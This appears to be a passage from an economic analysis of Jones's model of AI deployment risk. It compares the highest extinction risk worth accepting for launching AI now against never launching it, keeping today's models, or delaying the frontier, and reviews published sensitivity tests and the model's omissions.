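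If AI does not lengthen lives, the same condition favours waiting even for ten years, since 3.2% is more than 1.6%. But both launches are then worse than never having AI, because the cutoff against the no-AI path is 4.9% and the risk after waiting is still 7%. A launch therefore has to be better than both a later launch and no launch at all, and the delay row covers only the first comparison.

The condition is slightly biased towards speed because it multiplies the whole delayed future by the later chance of survival, including the years before the launch, which people live through whatever happens afterwards. For the ten-year delay with a 7% risk at the end, the simple condition favours launching now if the immediate risk is no more than 12.4%. Counting the first ten years as safe lowers that limit to 11.5%. The correction doesn't change the choice in either example.

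*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which sets out Binder's rule, has the same structure and uses the background hazard of 0.1% a year as the threshold for waiting. In Jones's model, for the first year of waiting to be worthwhile, it has to raise the chance of survival by about 0.2% if AI only makes people richer, and by about 0.65% if AI also halves the death rate.

The model can also be used to find the best time to launch. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. With the death rate halved and the years before launch counted properly, the best wait is a little over six years, when the risk is about 5%. Without the lower death rate, the best wait is about 22 years, when the risk is about 1%. The 5% lies between the 18.6% from Bostrom's undiscounted model and the 0.9% from Binder's, because Jones's planner counts future people but discounts them.

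### Forgoing AI and postponing it

At γ = 2, letting today's models spread lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 4.3%, while letting the frontier arrive ten years late lowers it to 1.6%. The difference is larger when AI halves the death rate. In that case, the spread of today's models lowers the cutoff by 0.4 percentage points, and eventually getting the frontier lowers it by 23 points.

When AI doesn't change the death rate, people who wait *T* years for it lose a share 1 − e^(−0.04T) of what they would lose by never having it. They lose 8% if they wait two years, 18% if they wait five, 33% if they wait ten and half if they wait 17. A planner would be indifferent between keeping today's models forever and getting the frontier about 53 years late. If AI halves the death rate, that delay rises to about two centuries.

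So an economist who has to simplify should first find out whether the policy would stop advanced AI or postpone it, because that matters much more than refining the estimate of what today's models can do.

A pause planned for two years could last much longer or never end. If AI would halve the death rate, avoiding a pause certain to last two years is worth a 1.3% loss in the chance of survival. If the pause has a one-in-ten chance of lasting twenty years, the acceptable loss rises to 2.2%. If it instead has a one-in-ten chance of never ending, the acceptable loss is 4.0%, more than for a certain delay of five years.

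### Larger gains from today's models

One point of extra growth might be too low. Anthropic's uncorrected estimate for current models was 1.8 points a year for ten years, which lowers the cutoff for the frozen-capability path to 3.9% at γ = 2, or to 28.3% if fast AI halves the death rate. Anthropic got 5 points a year when it counted rarely seen tasks. That would lower the 3.9% cutoff to 2.5%, still above the 1.6% for a ten-year delay.

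With the frozen-capability path as the comparison, the acceptable risk would fall to 1.6% only if consumption grew about 9.5% a year for the whole ten years. Today's models would have to produce almost as much growth in that decade as Jones assumes fast AI would.

The spread of today's models matters more if frontier AI adds less growth. If fast AI raised growth only to the 3.5% that surveyed economists expected, starting immediately, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 2.1% against a world without AI and 1.5% against the frozen-capability path. Accounting for the spread of today's models would therefore lower the cutoff by 29%, compared with 12% when fast AI brings 10% growth. The cutoff would still be lowest against the ten-year delay, at 0.7%.

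The table leaves out the spread of today's models, which would continue during a delay. If that spread adds a percentage point of growth during the wait, the ten-year figures fall from 1.6% to 1.3% and from 5.8% to 5.6%.

### Better medicine while people wait

On the no-AI path, lowering the death rate from 1% to 0.988% would be worth as much as the extra point of growth for ten years. Such a small reduction is enough partly because Jones assumes that lower mortality makes the population permanently larger, but mainly because life is valued highly compared with extra consumption.

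The frozen-capability row assumes that today's models save nobody. Suppose instead that better diagnosis and fewer medical errors cut the death rate by 5%, from 1% to 0.95%. If fast AI would halve the rate, the cutoff falls from 28.6% to 26.7%. A 10% cut brings it down to 24.7%. Nobody knows whether today's models could achieve either cut, but estimating their effect on the death rate matters more than refining the growth estimate.

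A major medical breakthrough would change the order of the paths. If specialised AI halved the death rate immediately and growth on its path stayed as in the table, that path's cutoff would fall from 28.5% to 3.7%. That is below the 5.8% for a ten-year delay without medical progress. The claim that postponement matters most fails in this case because it depends on the frontier being the only source of much longer lives.

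Better medicine also makes delay less harmful. If the death rate during a ten-year wait were 0.8%, avoiding the delay would be worth a 4.0% loss in the chance of survival instead of 5.8%. If specialised AI had already halved the death rate, avoiding the delay would be worth only 1.3%, all of it from getting rich sooner. Bostrom similarly finds that even if nobody died while waiting, launching eventually could still be best, because life afterwards might be much better.

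Slow clinical trials make less difference. If the death rate did not halve until ten years after the frontier arrived, on both paths, the cutoff would fall from 29.0% to 25.6% against no AI and from 5.8% to 5.2% against a ten-year delay.

### Risk that remains after a slowdown

A planner comparing two launch dates needs an estimate of the risk at each. The next table uses the survival condition to give the highest risk worth taking now, for γ = 2 and an AI that halves the death rate:

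| Risk remaining after the delay | Two-year delay | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| 7% | 8.2% | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 22.5% | 24.6% |

If a slowdown would leave a 20% risk, a planner might reasonably launch today at a 21% risk to save two years. People who oppose a slowdown because they doubt it would make AI safer are making this argument, and the model supports their conclusion if they are right about safety. But safety work has to lower the risk by only about 1.2 percentage points to justify a two-year delay that leaves a 7% risk.

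Because the condition compares chances of survival, a given percentage-point reduction in risk matters more when the risk is high. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of about 1%, while cutting it from 80% to 79% raises the chance from 20% to 21%, a relative gain of 5%.

Gan's model of two countries gives much larger reductions. In the favourable case, where the first country to finish can also make the other's AI safe, a two-year mutual pause cuts the risk from 80% to 6.7%, and a three-year pause cuts it to 2.3%. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the same pauses leave risks of 26.1% and 10.3%. Any of these reductions would easily justify the delay.

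A slowdown can remove most of the danger and still leave an AI that is not worth launching. Suppose that loss of control in Gan's model means extinction. If AI halves the death rate, all four remaining risks are below the cutoff of about 29% for the comparison with no AI. If AI only raises incomes, a planner with γ = 2 should accept the 2.3% risk and reject the other three.

### Published tests of Jones's model

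Most published sensitivity tests change the future with AI and keep the no-AI path fixed. For example, *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, lets AI change population growth as well as the death rate. If the population grows 1% a year without AI and 2% with it, the acceptable risk is 52%, compared with 30% in the original model. If extra people matter less the more there already are, the acceptable risk falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how fast their value declines.

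In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner vary utility curvature, the discount rate and growth with AI, which ranges from 5% to 40% a year, but they keep growth without AI at 1.75%. They acknowledge in a footnote that this rate could be lower, because of ageing populations and harder research, or higher, because of AI in narrow fields, but they do not test either case.

In its preferred case, with a γ of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth with AI, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28% (one passage misprints this as 0.0028%). This is far below Jones's cutoffs because of a different assumption about the value of life, not a different view of AI. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Using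 Jones's six and leaving all the other inputs unchanged would raise the cutoff to 15.8%.

The choice of comparison path changes the acceptable risk by about the same proportion in both versions. A ten-year delay lowers it from 0.28% to 0.09% in one and from 15.8% to 5.1% in the other, about a third of the original in each case. So people who disagree strongly about the value of life, and therefore about how much risk is acceptable, can still agree on the proportion by which the choice of path changes that risk.

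Houlden's post comes closest to testing the comparison path. Besides adding ordinary growth to Jones's first model, Houlden models a six-month pause that lowers AI's annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Growth is 30% once AI is running. The pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.27%, but lowers it by around 0.4% in unfavourable cases. It helps only if γ is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. These results are for a very short delay and depend on a safety benefit that Houlden assumed.

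None of these works puts the no-AI, frozen-capability and delayed-frontier paths side by side.

### What the model leaves out

Jones's planner faces all the risk on the day AI arrives. If the risk were spread evenly over the first ten years instead, people would enjoy some of the benefits before anything went wrong, and the highest total risk the planner would accept at γ = 2, compared with no AI, would rise slightly from 4.9% to 5.3%. If the risk never ended, the planner would accept much less of it, and would refuse AI that added more than about 0.1% a year to the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner also try a risk that keeps rising as the economy grows, and in their preferred case the planner never builds the AI. Their very high value of life explains part of that result, but a rising risk would be hard to justify on Jones's figures too.

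The model also gives everyone the same consumption and the same chance of dying. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk. At γ = 2 and with no change in the death rate, someone who consumes half the average would accept a 10.0% risk rather than go without AI, and someone who consumes twice the average would accept 2.4%. Both figures assume that AI makes everyone richer at the same rate. If the gains went mainly to people who were already rich, the poor would face the same risk of extinction for much smaller gains. A ten-year delay is also far worse for an 80-year-old than for a child, but the model gives them the same life expectancy.

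The governments and companies that will decide also differ from a planner acting for everyone. Binder notes in his post that a government threatened by nuclear war might put its own chance of destruction near 1% a year, ten times the hazard to humanity in his example. It would then launch AI at a risk of nearly 9%, although waiting until the risk was below 1% would be best for humanity. Publishing a new safety technique could increase the danger if it made AI just safe enough for such a government to launch.

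The most serious omission is that the model doesn't connect the length of a delay to the risk that remains afterward. That risk depends on what people do during the delay. In Gan's scenario, halving the danger from later models takes about eight months if a lab uses its usual 5% of computing power for safety research, and 2.9 months if it uses all of it. Starting from a 10% risk, a year of the usual effort would leave about 3.7%, and a year of full effort about 0.6%. If the lab instead gave all its computing power to customers for a year, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest pause, it would do no safety research and the risk would still be 10%. These rates come from a guess about how well safety research works. Even so, the three pauses would look almost the same in a growth forecast, though only the first two are worth having, because they reduce the risk.
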